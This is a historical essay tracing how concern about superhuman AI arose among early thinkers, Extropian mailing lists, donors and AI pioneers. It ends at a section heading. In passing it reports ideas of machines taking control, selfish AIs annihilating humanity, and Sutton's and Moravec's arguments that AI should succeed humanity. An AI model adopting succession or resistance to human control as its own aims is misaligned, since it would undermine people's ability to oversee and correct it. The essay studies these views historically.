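Yudkowsky gave his predecessors little attention for years. As late as January 2006, he maintained that there were no major existing works on the subject for him to cite. But a paper on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, by Yudkowsky (2010) and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, opens with Good and his "intelligence explosion", then mentions Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as "later authors" who had given it other names. This follows the order of publication, but Yudkowsky had learned of the idea through Vinge.

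Good also reached one leader of the field more directly. Muehlhauser, who took over the Singularity Institute in 2011, has described coming across Good's famous paragraph before he knew what transhumanism or the Singularity was. He thought it was probably correct and that it changed everything. His testimony is as strong as Yudkowsky's about page 47, but he joined an existing organisation, so it helps to explain how the field grew more than how it started.

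Good's 1970 call for an association to study the question had much less effect. Muehlhauser thought the first such association was the Extropy Institute or, on a stricter reading, the Singularity Institute, founded in 2000. Neither is known to have been founded in response to Good's call.

The idea of an intelligence explosion would probably have entered the discussion without I. J. Good. In 1949, according to a passage in Muehlhauser's timeline, von Neumann said that above a critical level of complexity, machines that build other machines could set off an "explosive" process in which each machine produced successors more capable than itself. Solomonoff also wrote about the idea in 1985. But the field would have lacked Good's name for the process and his very short, clear argument for it, which probably helped to spread the idea.

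### Turing and Wiener arrive late

Turing predicted that machines would take control in a radio talk that few people were likely to come across for a long time. His mother, Sara Turing, printed the text in her 1959 biography of him, and the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* reprinted it in 1996, the year Yudkowsky announced his essay. Vinge did not cite the talk. Turing's 1950 paper was famous throughout, but it is about whether machines can think. If his worries reached the founders early on, it was probably through Good.

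Muehlhauser's timeline of the main new ideas about catastrophic risk from AI up to 1993 leaves out Wiener, which is its most surprising omission. Muehlhauser had research assistants to help him find these ideas, and he included a Czech play, several novels and a 1966 book by Cade on a world run by "mechanical ministers". The idea now most associated with Wiener is the danger that a machine will do what people ask rather than what they want. Muehlhauser lists it under 1947 and credits the science-fiction writer Jack Williamson. In Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", robots built to protect people from harm lobotomise those who resist their care.

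Wiener's point might have reached the subculture earlier through Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, where Wiener had taught. In 1984 Minsky wrote an afterword to Vinge's *True Names* in which he warned against handing goals to powerful machines and used "The Monkey's Paw" to explain why. He may have got the example from Wiener, but the story is well known and he could have thought of it himself.

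### How the canon was made

Muehlhauser published his timeline in March 2012. Dai asked him whether it had been worth the time, since knowing who first had an idea did little to help people decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help to estimate how often people reached conclusions about AI risk independently. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea that was new to him, but he had not found one.

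This suggests that by 2012 the founders had either absorbed the early writers' ideas or worked them out independently. The evidence is weaker than it looks because Muehlhauser was searching for earlier versions of ideas he already had, and such a search tends to miss whatever does not resemble them. For example, he omitted Wiener, whose argument about slow operators has no entry of its own.

Some readers objected to the survey for a different reason. In the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, one person laughed at the section on Yudkowsky and thought it premature to put him in "the pantheon of history". Another asked Muehlhauser to describe Vinge as a "professor of computer science" as well as a novelist, because people often dismissed AI risk as science fiction and the title "would probably help a lot". Vinge's own essay gave his department as Mathematical Sciences. The suggested description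 was not false, but the reader chose it with sceptics in mind.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the canon to a much larger audience. Bostrom suggested that Good might have been the first to set out the essentials of the intelligence explosion. He also remarked that most of AI's pioneers had not considered machines more intelligent than people, even though they expected human-level machines soon. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of an unbroken scientific tradition. If most of the pioneers ignored the question, others must have kept discussing it, and the documents suggest that these were largely science-fiction writers and the Extropians.

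Russell did the most to bring Wiener into the field. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which he wrote with three Berkeley colleagues, opens with Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into a machine. It then describes a game in which a robot has to learn what its human partner wants from what the partner does. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell used the same sentence to argue against the usual practice of giving machines fixed objectives. He came to the worry independently, so Wiener may have supplied the wording more than the idea, though the 2016 paper presented the problem to its readers in Wiener's words.

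The subculture also influenced the mainstream, and rather earlier. A copy of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* saved in 2013 quotes Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which summarises Yudkowsky's argument that designers should build in friendliness from the start. Students using that textbook could learn about the control problem from Yudkowsky, who had no university degree and had first published on a transhumanist mailing list.

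### What a late-found ancestor can prove

One can defend the scientific account without claiming that Turing or Wiener influenced the people who built the field. Critics often say that fear of AI is a symptom of something else, such as a transhumanist's wish for immortality or a company's efforts to get attention. A fair answer is that Wiener, a leading mathematician at MIT, published much the same fear in *Science* in 1960. He had no stake in an AI company, and the Extropian movement did not yet exist. Whether or not Yudkowsky had ever heard of him, Wiener's article shows that a competent scientist could reach this fear by thinking about machines, so the fear is not peculiar to one subculture.

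The list of early warnings is a selection of the scientists who worried. People who use it seldom mention Samuel, who knew more about learning programs than Wiener did and thought the fear baseless. Bostrom's remark implies that the worriers were a small minority. They were also not fully independent of one another, because Turing and Wiener had both read Butler, and Good had talked about intelligent machines with Turing. The list can show that the question is scientifically respectable, but it is poor evidence that scientists as a group thought the danger was real, and no evidence about who persuaded the institutes' founders.

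The table applies the three checks to each author. Vinge is included because most of Good's early influence passed through him.

| Author | Cited while the field was forming? | What the founders say | The field without him | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Not by Vinge in 1993; in Muehlhauser's timeline by 2012 | Yudkowsky credits Vinge instead | Probably much the same, apart from his effect on Good | Mostly retrospective canon |
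| Wiener | Not by Vinge in 1993 or Muehlhauser in 2012; by Russell in 2016 | Russell quotes him as an early statement of the problem | Much the same until the 2010s; some later work might have begun differently | Retrospective canon that later gained some influence |
| Good | By Vinge in 1993 and the Singularity Institute by 2010 | Muehlhauser was struck by the 1965 paragraph; Yudkowsky met the idea through Vinge | The idea would probably have arrived anyway, with a different name | Causal influence, at first mainly indirect |
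| Vinge | Yes, and Yudkowsky joined a debate on his essay in 1998 | Yudkowsky says one sentence decided his career | Yudkowsky might have started later or on another path | Strong causal influence |

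## What do the early figures' ties to transhumanist groups show?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and several other people who shaped early work on superhuman AI had ties to the same circles. Robin Hanson, the economist who ran the 1998 debate on Vinge's essay, got comments from Bostrom and from Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist who later joined Bostrom's Oxford institute. Ben Goertzel endorsed Yudkowsky's first book-length work on AI. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, posted on a list that Yudkowsky started, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. The table lists their ties and each person's earliest known clear statement about danger from AI. Earlier statements may exist, since the first years of the Extropians' archive are closed.

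| Person | Transhumanist ties | Role | Earliest known statement on danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extropians' list by November 1996; founder of the SL4 list | Co-founder of the Singularity Institute, 2000 | December 1998, while he still argued for haste |
| Nick Bostrom | Extropians' list from the mid-1990s; co-founder, with David Pearce, of the World Transhumanist Association, 1998 | Head of the Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024 | By September 1998, in "Predictions from Philosophy?" |
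| Robin Hanson | Extropians' list | Economist; organiser of the 1998 debate | 1998, as a sceptic about sudden change |
| Anders Sandberg | Swedish transhumanist movement; 1998 debate | Researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute | By 2008, in a survey of experts on extinction |
| Ben Goertzel | Wrote on the Extropians in 2000; later chaired Humanity+ | AI researcher; for a time research director of the Singularity Institute | By 2010, accepting some risk but rejecting the institute's version |
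| Shane Legg | SL4 list | Co-founder of DeepMind, 2010 | By 2008, in his doctoral thesis |

The early figures generally had ties to transhumanist groups before they voiced worry about AI, as we would expect if they had learned the worry from other transhumanists. But Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to found the field, spent his first years on the Extropians' mailing list arguing that the worry was a mistake.

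### Yudkowsky's argument for haste

Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (September 2000) described the Extropians as wanting to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. By these standards, Yudkowsky's 1996 advice to hurry towards the Singularity was not unusual. He soon believed he had a proof that this advice was right, which he reconstructed in his 2008 essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, now on the site Read the Sequences.

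Yudkowsky thought he could ignore the possibility that life has no meaning, because every outcome would then be worth zero and building a superintelligence would change nothing. If p is the chance that life has a meaning, and D is how much better things would go in that case if somebody built a superintelligence, then the expected gain from building it is pD, which is positive whenever D is, however small p may be. He took D to be positive because people had never managed to agree on the meaning of life and would need something smarter to find it for them. His reply to anyone who objected that the machine would wipe out humanity was that the critic believed either that wiping out humanity was right, which there was no reason to think, or that nothing was right, which left him no grounds for objecting.

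The older Yudkowsky said this argument had more flaws than he could count. The zero is irrelevant, because equal values cancel, and the argument would be the same if every outcome were worth 100. A worse mistake was to assume that any mind clever enough to discover what is right would feel bound to do it. He added that memory is fallible and that rereading his old writings was too painful, so his reconstruction alone would be weak evidence. But the list's archive shows that he relied on the same assumption in December 1998.

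### Bostrom's objection

That month Bostrom denied on the list that the moral choice was to bring about a singularity "no matter what". He argued that if people alive at the time ought to have the chance to survive into the world that followed, that should affect when and how hard anyone pushed for a singularity. Yudkowsky answered that if this really was the moral thing to do, the superintelligences would work it out and be bound by it too. If they were not bound by morality, there would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying.

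Bostrom thought this confused knowing what is good with wanting to do it. Some very intelligent people are wicked, and he saw no reason why that should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives and a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if people got the values wrong, and challenged Bostrom to define "human". He warned that a machine with a rigid definition might keep people alive forever, forbid them to change themselves or even relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. He also argued that errors in the first set of rules would either cancel out or amplify one another, and that nobody could say which. He gave built-in constraints a 1% chance of leading to a good outcome where the alternative was extermination, and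 even then only if people gave up enhancing their own intelligence or accepted the same constraints. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that would run over anyone who tried to slow it down.

Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that people should climb onto the truck early, while it was still slow, and get into the driver's seat. He conceded that humanity might be doomed if the designers chose the wrong values. But he thought they could reduce the risk, for example with a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. He would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, because people want to survive. Another member, John Clark, said that nobody could outsmart something vastly more intelligent than himself. Bostrom (1998) answered in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality* that coercion was the wrong approach,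 and that the machines' values should be chosen so that they would not want to hurt anyone.

Yudkowsky saw, as Wiener had, that a machine could follow a badly worded purpose to a horrible result. This objection was better than the conclusion he drew from it, that the machine should have no fixed purpose. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to understand perfectly well what people meant by "good", and thought the difficulty was making it care. A few months later he described the alternative, in which selection pressures produce selfish AIs that annihilate humanity and take its resources.

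Bostrom hoped to write a paper that Christmas on controlling a superintelligence. No such paper is known to have come out of that holiday, but he addressed the subject in a 2003 academic paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It argued that a machine might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in days, and that people should think of such machines as potentially independent agents.

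### Extinction, but from nanotechnology

Yudkowsky already feared human extinction at this time, but he expected it to come from nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote in 1999 and 2000, he proposed using AI to prevent it. He argued that somebody had to build a self-redesigning machine before a nanotechnological war destroyed everyone. His target was 2010, though he preferred 2005. Programmers around the world would develop the core of the system as free, open software, and a new industry would grow up around it. He hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually pay for a nonprofit to run the effort.

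He also expected opposition. He wrote that supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI, and evade the rules if resistance failed. If some laws became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. Critics looking for a Silicon Valley ideology in the field's past will find a good deal of it in this plan, though he did not yet think that AI needed to be made safe. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, written in March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) was still dismissing a fellow member's predictions about a superintelligence as "stupid", by which he meant reasoning too poor for a mind of that level.

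### The turn to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky described what changed his mind in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, another of the 2008 essays on Read the Sequences. In 2000 it occurred to him that even if life had no meaning, some people might still prefer that an AI not kill them. His theory implied that in a meaningless world no one would be obliged to respect that preference. But people who wanted to survive even then would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that promised to spare them, and the conflict would delay the Singularity in the case he did care about, where life had meaning.

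Yudkowsky also thought of Brian Atkins, who had put up the money to start the Singularity Institute. Atkins would presumably rather live, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his help for a project that Atkins would regret supporting. So he set out to design a fallback morality for the machine to use if it found no meaning. He considered this a minor fix, but it forced him to ask for the first time how a programmer could put a morality into a machine, instead of relying on the machine's own insight. He later thought that the detailed work had changed him and that his reasons for starting it hardly mattered.

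This account is one man's memory of his private thoughts, written eight years later in a series of essays meant to teach readers from his mistakes. No letter or post from 2000 is known to confirm the part about Atkins. The archive does show that other people were pressing the institute on the point. In a thread that November, someone called Brian, presumably Atkins, told the Extropians that the institute planned to make progress on "safety" as it went along. A member called Spike thanked him for the reassurance and hoped that people could live beside AI as chimpanzees live beside people. Emlyn wrote in *Re: Humor* that chimpanzees were a bad example and that the best people could hope for was the status of insects.

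By the spring of 2001 Yudkowsky had finished a long draft of *Creating Friendly AI*. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction published in May on Ray Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI, defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are on the whole beneficial to people. *Creating Friendly AI* dealt more with the structure of a machine's goals than with which goals to give it. Yudkowsky argued that an AI's psychology could differ greatly from a human's, and that many of the differences would depend on its designers. He had taken up Bostrom's question two and a half years after calling Bostrom's proposal exactly wrong.

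Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superintelligence and still disliked regulation. In the contents list he sent to the Extropians in April 2001, a chapter on policy marks both regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign, and only "selective support" with a plus. His views were also still changing. LessWrong's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to his essays on this period, dates the change to 2000–2003. He later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of somebody else.

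Yudkowsky's worry was a break with his own optimism, but he stayed in the subculture, working out the worry among Extropians and keeping their main ambition. Bostrom made no such break. He raised the objection in the year he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and in *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) welcomed a new way of thinking that denied that the human condition is fixed. He wanted superintelligences to be kind to people and let them upload their minds, and he wanted humanity to survive partly so that it could change. His fear and his hopes depended on the belief that superhuman machines were coming, and in the 1990s few people outside these circles expected them soon.

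### What passed between the members

Some of the field's vocabulary came directly from the lists. In August 1998 Bostrom sent the Extropians a definition of "superintelligence" as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field (Bostrom 1998, *FAQ*). Almost the same definition opens *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, his journal article arguing that such machines would probably arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. In the December argument, Yudkowsky used the word "singleton" for the single power into which everyone might merge. Bostrom answered without needing an explanation, and he later made it a technical term for a world with one supreme decision-maker. Legg suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel as a book title, although the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

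SL4 took its name from level four of Yudkowsky's scale of "future shock", which he explained in *Re: META* as a measure of what no longer shocked a person. Someone at level two could think calmly about exploring the galaxy. Level four stood for superhuman intelligence, so the name implied that members already took it for granted. RationalWiki, a site hostile to the Rationalists, traces some of the first users of *LessWrong* to SL4 and the Extropians' list. By October 2013, Yudkowsky wanted to pass the growth of the community to the Center for Applied Rationality as far as possible and use his own institute for research workshops, as he said in a conversation about its strategy published by Open Philanthropy (2013).

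Critics mention money more than any other tie, and the best-known donor is Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Thiel gave to the Singularity Institute from the mid-2000s and supported the Singularity Summit, a conference the institute ran from 2006. He also moved in wider transhumanist circles. In a 2015 discussion on The WELL, R. U. Sirius, the first editor of Humanity+'s magazine, began his account of the magazine's origins with a party at Thiel's house.

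Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco, while they were starting DeepMind. They met Thiel through the event, and his firm, Founders Fund, became one of the company's first investors. The details come from what the participants told journalists years later, but nobody disputes the investment. The investment connects the Singularity Institute to one of the most important AI companies. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, since DeepMind set out to build general AI and Thiel could have backed it because he liked the founders or expected a profit. The conference attracted people who wanted to make AI safe and people who wanted to build it soon, and Legg wanted to do both.

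Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, is a clearer case of someone recruited to the concern about AI itself. He read Yudkowsky's essays in the late 2000s, went to meet him and became a donor. He was an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. His co-founders, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, did not come from the transhumanist groups.

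In an interview excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily (2022), Sandberg, who belonged to these groups, said they mattered mainly as "intellectual salons" where people found questions that they later worked on professionally. His examples were Bostrom on existential risk and Yudkowsky on AI. This description fits the 1998 list debates well, but it leaves out Atkins and Thiel, whose money made it easier for Yudkowsky to turn a hobby into a job.

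### What membership can prove

The Singularity Institute came out of the Extropian and Singularitarian mailing lists, whose archives show direct contact between the early figures. This history makes it very hard to argue that the institutions of AI safety grew only out of computer science.

Membership in a transhumanist group does not prove what a member believed, and disagreements among the early figures suggest that transhumanism by itself did not produce the fear of AI. Yudkowsky and Bostrom took opposite sides in 1998, while Clark doubted that anyone could control a superintelligence at all. Hanson doubted that one machine would suddenly leap ahead of everyone else, and his long debate with Yudkowsky on this point became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, but in 2010 he published *The Singularity Institute's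 Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He accepted that advanced AI carried risks, perhaps even of extinction, but rejected the claim that a machine without a provably Friendly design would probably destroy humanity. He complained that he had to construct the argument for that claim himself because nobody at the institute had written it down clearly.

Not everyone who engaged with fears about AI came from transhumanist groups. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of the institute, in 2012. He later led Open Philanthropy, which became one of the institute's larger funders.

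The records better support a narrower charge, Torres's claim that the field began with a posthuman goal. In 1998, Bostrom told Yudkowsky that a superintelligence's values should protect human survival "as well as" people's gradual change into posthumans. This does not show that people who joined the field later, through machine learning or a university course, have the same goal. Showing that would require evidence from them.

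The ties may reflect where people could discuss superhuman AI as well as who was likely to worry about it. Bostrom complained in 1997 that questions too broad for any one specialist were usually ignored or left to politicians and the popular press. Suppose the worry about superhuman AI occurred to one computer scientist in a thousand and one Extropian in a thousand. The Extropian could post it to the list that evening and read objections the next morning, while the scientist would have had to raise it at a conference on some other subject. After ten years, most of the people who had developed the worry by arguing about it would be Extropians, even though Extropians had been no more likely to have it.

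This probably explains only part of the pattern. The numbers were surely not equal, because someone who already expects machines to surpass people is much more likely to ask what they will do next. The Extropians' archive cannot show how large each effect was, because it contains only people who joined.

Earlier writers came to worry about AI without a transhumanist group. Good was worried by 1959, and Muehlhauser's timeline also lists Dennis Feltham Jones, whose novel *Colossus* (1966) describes a military arms race that leads to a takeover by machines. Neither corresponded with a group of people who expected to spend their lives on the problem.

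People with these ties differed most clearly from people without them in what they wanted done. In 2000 Bill Joy called for moratoria, a form of the relinquishment that Yudkowsky's draft rejected a year later. As late as 2010, Yudkowsky's institute argued that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce and that building a Friendly AI was the better course.

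## Were mainstream AI and robotics pioneers transhumanists too?

Some eminent researchers in AI and robotics expected much the same future as the Extropians. In the 1980s and 1990s, Marvin Minsky at MIT and Hans Moravec at Carnegie Mellon University predicted in print that machines would surpass humanity, and both welcomed the prospect. If their views were typical of the field, the scientific and transhumanist accounts of AI safety's origins would describe largely the same people.

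The word "transhumanist" is too loose to test whether mainstream pioneers were transhumanists, because it combines beliefs that people can hold separately. One is that machines will surpass people. Another is that people should merge with such machines or make way for them. Someone can hold both beliefs without thinking that controlling the machines will be a problem.

### Minsky's mind-children

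In a 1960s passage quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, Minsky wrote that it was unreasonable to think machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He left open whether people could keep control of them, "assuming that we would want to".

In the *Scientific American* article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered "Yes, but they will be our children". He argued that medicine had raised the average human lifespan but not the maximum, which seemed to stay near 115 years. People who wanted to live longer would therefore have to replace their worn-out parts, eventually including the brain. He thought replacing the brain was feasible because a copy would only need to reproduce enough of what each part did to have the same effect on the other parts.

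Minsky also thought a person's memories would take up little storage space. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed memory experiments and found that nobody could take in and retain more than about two bits of information per second for long. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that comes to about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. Minsky admitted that the experiments were not much like real life and only assumed that skills such as painting and skiing had similar limits.

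The new minds might think a million times faster than people, which Minsky presented as an advantage. Vinge had used the same ratio a year earlier in his warning about the prisoner in the house. The control Minsky wrote about was control of wealth, which nanotechnology would make easy to get, and he urged care with anything able to reproduce itself, including humans. He worried about people who were resigned to dying. At least three quarters of the audiences he had informally polled thought human lives were already too long, and he wondered whether people who felt they had little to lose might be dangerous.

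Minsky knew about the control problem, as his 1984 afterword to *True Names* shows. He may have said so little about it in 1994 because he saw no point in talking about "us" and "them". If people gradually turn into the machines, there is nobody left for the machines to threaten. But Minsky also expected people to build minds from scratch, and this reasoning does not apply to those. He asked how many "mind-children" people should produce and who should decide their attributes, but did not answer.

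Minsky was close to the transhumanists for decades. He wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology, and called its thinking "technically sound". He also supervised Drexler's doctorate at MIT and advised the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, from its earliest days. His support mattered to people who could not judge the chemistry. A 1987 editorial in the home-computing magazine COMPUTE! cited Minsky's backing when it assured readers that Drexler was not "a mystic on the fringes of modern science".

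At the Extropians' Extro-3 conference in 1997, Drexler publicly presented Minsky with the bracelet that Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them, gives new members. Minsky also signed an open letter by scientists in support of cryonics and sat on Alcor's scientific advisory board, according to Cryonics magazine (2016), which Alcor publishes. After Minsky died in 2016, Alcor would neither confirm nor deny that he had arranged to be frozen.

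### Moravec in *Extropy*

Moravec helped design planetary rovers for NASA as a doctoral student at Stanford, according to Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, and then became a principal research scientist at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. Harvard University Press published his book *Mind Children* in 1988. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes learning as a faster kind of evolution than genetic evolution. He expected robots to repeat the history of animals. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), he forecast machines with the senses and movement of reptiles within the decade, and machines that learned like mammals over the next half century.

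He told the writer Charles Platt, in *Superhumanism*, that robots would be as intelligent as people by 2040 and would then displace them as the dominant form of life. This did not trouble him, because he thought the robots would love us. According to an account of one of his later books that reached the Extropians' list as *FYI:psychoceramics*, he expected most people to live in idle comfort while an adventurous few moved into robot bodies or cyberspace.

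Moravec's reasoning was partly about competition. In May 2000, Robin Hanson quoted to the Extropians a passage in which Moravec argued that long-term survival "requires change in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors and predators keep improving. On this view, even an immortal person would have to keep changing, perhaps until little of the original was left, so merging with machines would have much the same result as making way for them. At most, the argument shows that competition would force people to change, not that they should be glad about it or expect kindness from whatever wins.

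Moravec published in the Extropians' own magazine, but his article began as a speech at a library technology conference in Chicago, according to Elon University. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) argued that humans are badly suited to space, which would belong to increasingly intelligent machines. *Extropy* printed it in March 1993, directly after Max More's editorial, as the contents list in Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2* shows. Moravec's employer, the Robotics Institute, still lists the *Extropy* version among his publications.

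The Extropians learned a good deal from the academics. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* lists ten books that cover the basics of their thought, including *Mind Children*, *Engines of Creation* and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*.

Outsiders objected to Moravec's view of humanity's place in this future. Goertzel recounts an exchange with the cultural critic Mark Dery, in which Moravec compared the fate of humans to that of extinct reptiles and regarded some human cultures as worse failures than others. When Dery said that he would not equate failed reptiles with the people at the bottom of society, Moravec replied, "But I would".

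### Solomonoff's arithmetic

Ray Solomonoff attended the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College, which he considered the start of modern AI. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) tried to calculate how quickly machines might go from matching one person to far exceeding all computer scientists together. He used two equations, in which *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting machines as members, *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on AI computers. Both *c* and *x* start at 1.

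- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*: the community grows as people buy more machines.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*: the more researchers there are, the faster computing gets cheaper.

Solomonoff set *A* at about 0.17, so that a community of constant size would halve the price of computing every four years. In his equations, though, cheaper computing adds machine researchers, who make computing cheaper still, so *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. He estimated that by 2025 ten thousand machines, each with the power of a human brain, would cost $100 million. With another $10 million spent each year, *c* would reach infinity about eleven years later.

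Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, and predicted growth of at least a hundredfold instead. The calculation also assumes that each additional researcher helps as much as the last. He noted that the steady fall in prices had depended on radically new technologies, and that expecting more of them indefinitely was a matter of faith.

The paper does not discuss people merging with machines or making way for them. Solomonoff feared "future shock", as if relativity, aeroplanes, fusion bombs and lasers had all arrived in one year. He wanted the machines to predict the results of social policies and to explain new technologies to people, who he thought would be foolish to use any they could not understand.

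Solomonoff came close to the control problem in his remarks on prediction. Some predictions come true because people hear them, so a machine might have several to choose from, each of which would be correct if published. In his example, publishing one prediction would lead to people being hurt, and publishing another would not. The machine would then be choosing what happened, so he suggested giving it "ethical guidelines" or leaving the choice to a human. He did not ask whether the machine would follow the guidelines.

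### Fredkin and Regis

Edward Fredkin, who directed MIT's large computing laboratory, Project MAC, in the early 1970s, thought that control would be a problem. Pamela McCorduck interviewed him for her well-known history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), which came out nine years before *Extropy* began. He told her that machines with goals of their own would come eventually, whatever people did, and that it would be very hard to keep something a million times more intelligent than oneself as a slave.

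Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), which Yudkowsky grew up with, is a contemporary report on these circles. Regis wrote about Moravec and Drexler alongside cryonicists and would-be space colonists, and subtitled the book "Science Slightly Over the Edge". He knew some of the scientists and had edited a 1985 collection that included an essay by Minsky. The book is good evidence that a contemporary saw the professors and the enthusiasts as part of the same scene, but weak evidence about ordinary AI researchers, because Regis was looking for people with extraordinary ideas.

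### Sutton's case for succession

The most prominent recent advocate of machine successors is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and should not fear it. He gave the argument in four steps in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025:

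1. No government or organisation can decide on behalf of humanity how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain power and resources.

The last step is questionable, since the most intelligent people do not usually hold the most power. Yudkowsky and Bostrom could accept most of this argument and still conclude that the control problem is urgent. Sutton reaches a different conclusion because he sees AIs as humanity's offspring, as Moravec did, and thinks people could be proud of them. The four steps do not show that he is right. He also distrusts calls for central control of AI, and prefers that people and machines with different goals learn to cooperate.

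| Person | Machines will surpass people | People should merge with them or make way | Control is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | Yes | Yes, by replacing body and brain | Yes in 1984; hardly mentioned in 1994 |
| Moravec | Yes, after about 2040 | Yes, with a few people merging | No, he expected friendly robots |
| Solomonoff | Yes | Not discussed in 1985 | Only in passing; he feared the pace of change |
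| Fredkin | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Sutton | Yes | Yes, by making way | No, he distrusts attempts at central control |

### How typical were they?

Minsky and Moravec published these views through Harvard University Press and *Scientific American*, and MIT gave Drexler a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology. Minsky and Moravec were two of transhumanism's favourite authors and already held senior posts in computer science, which counts against describing transhumanism as a fringe movement that later infiltrated the field.

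But eminent researchers can hold views that few of their colleagues share. In 1985 Solomonoff complained that too few people in AI were working on a general theory of intelligence, because commercial work on expert systems, programs that store specialist knowledge, had lured away many of the best graduate students. People building such programs had little professional reason to think about humanity's successors. The science journalist John Horgan (2026) recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* that when he went to see Minsky in 1993, others warned him against asking too bluntly about the "falling fortunes" of AI.

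Some colleagues openly disagreed. Joseph Weizenbaum, who also taught computer science at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should never hand some tasks to computers, however capable computers become. Drexler met resistance in his own field. In the preface to *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), he complained that molecular manufacturing had been a taboo subject in the United States for a decade, which he blamed on a public misreading of his book. Inside Science quoted the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks calling revival after cryonics "an abjectly false hope".

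No known survey from the period asked AI researchers about these beliefs, so we can only guess how many silently agreed with Minsky. The five men in the table are not a fair sample, because people remember them partly for saying such things. The evidence best fits the view that an eminent, outspoken minority of researchers held these beliefs. The Extropians read their books more eagerly than most computer scientists did.

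The Extropians found mainly hope in *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for the Singularity was close to what Moravec, a leading roboticist, had been saying for years. When Yudkowsky and Bostrom warned about superintelligence, they were disagreeing with Moravec as well as with many of their fellow Extropians.

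## Did researchers outside transhumanist circles reach the same worry on their own?

Minsky, Moravec and Drexler moved in the same circles as the Extropians, so their views are not evidence of what a computer scientist without such contacts would have concluded. Wiener feared losing control of machines before those circles existed. Independence is harder to establish from about 1990, because transhumanist ideas were by then reaching computer scientists through books and conferences.

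A historian can look for four kinds of link:

- **Citation:** the researcher cites transhumanist writers.
- **Acquaintance:** the researcher knew them or attended their meetings.
- **Funding:** the same donors paid for both.
- **Vocabulary:** the researcher uses their terms, such as "singularity" or "Friendly AI".

"Transhumanist writers" here includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the authors the Extropians read most, among them Vinge, Moravec, Drexler and Kurzweil. The term excludes I. J. Good, but a researcher who quoted him after 1993 may have found him through Vinge.

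A researcher with no known link to transhumanist circles counts as independent. Someone who had the worry first and met the transhumanists' version later, or who knew their version but relied mainly on other reasons, counts as partly dependent. Someone whose own account traces the worry to transhumanist writers counts as dependent. People do not cite everything they have read, so a grade of "independent" is always provisional. It also doesn't rule out the influence of science fiction, which hardly anyone in AI can have avoided.

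### Harm from obedience

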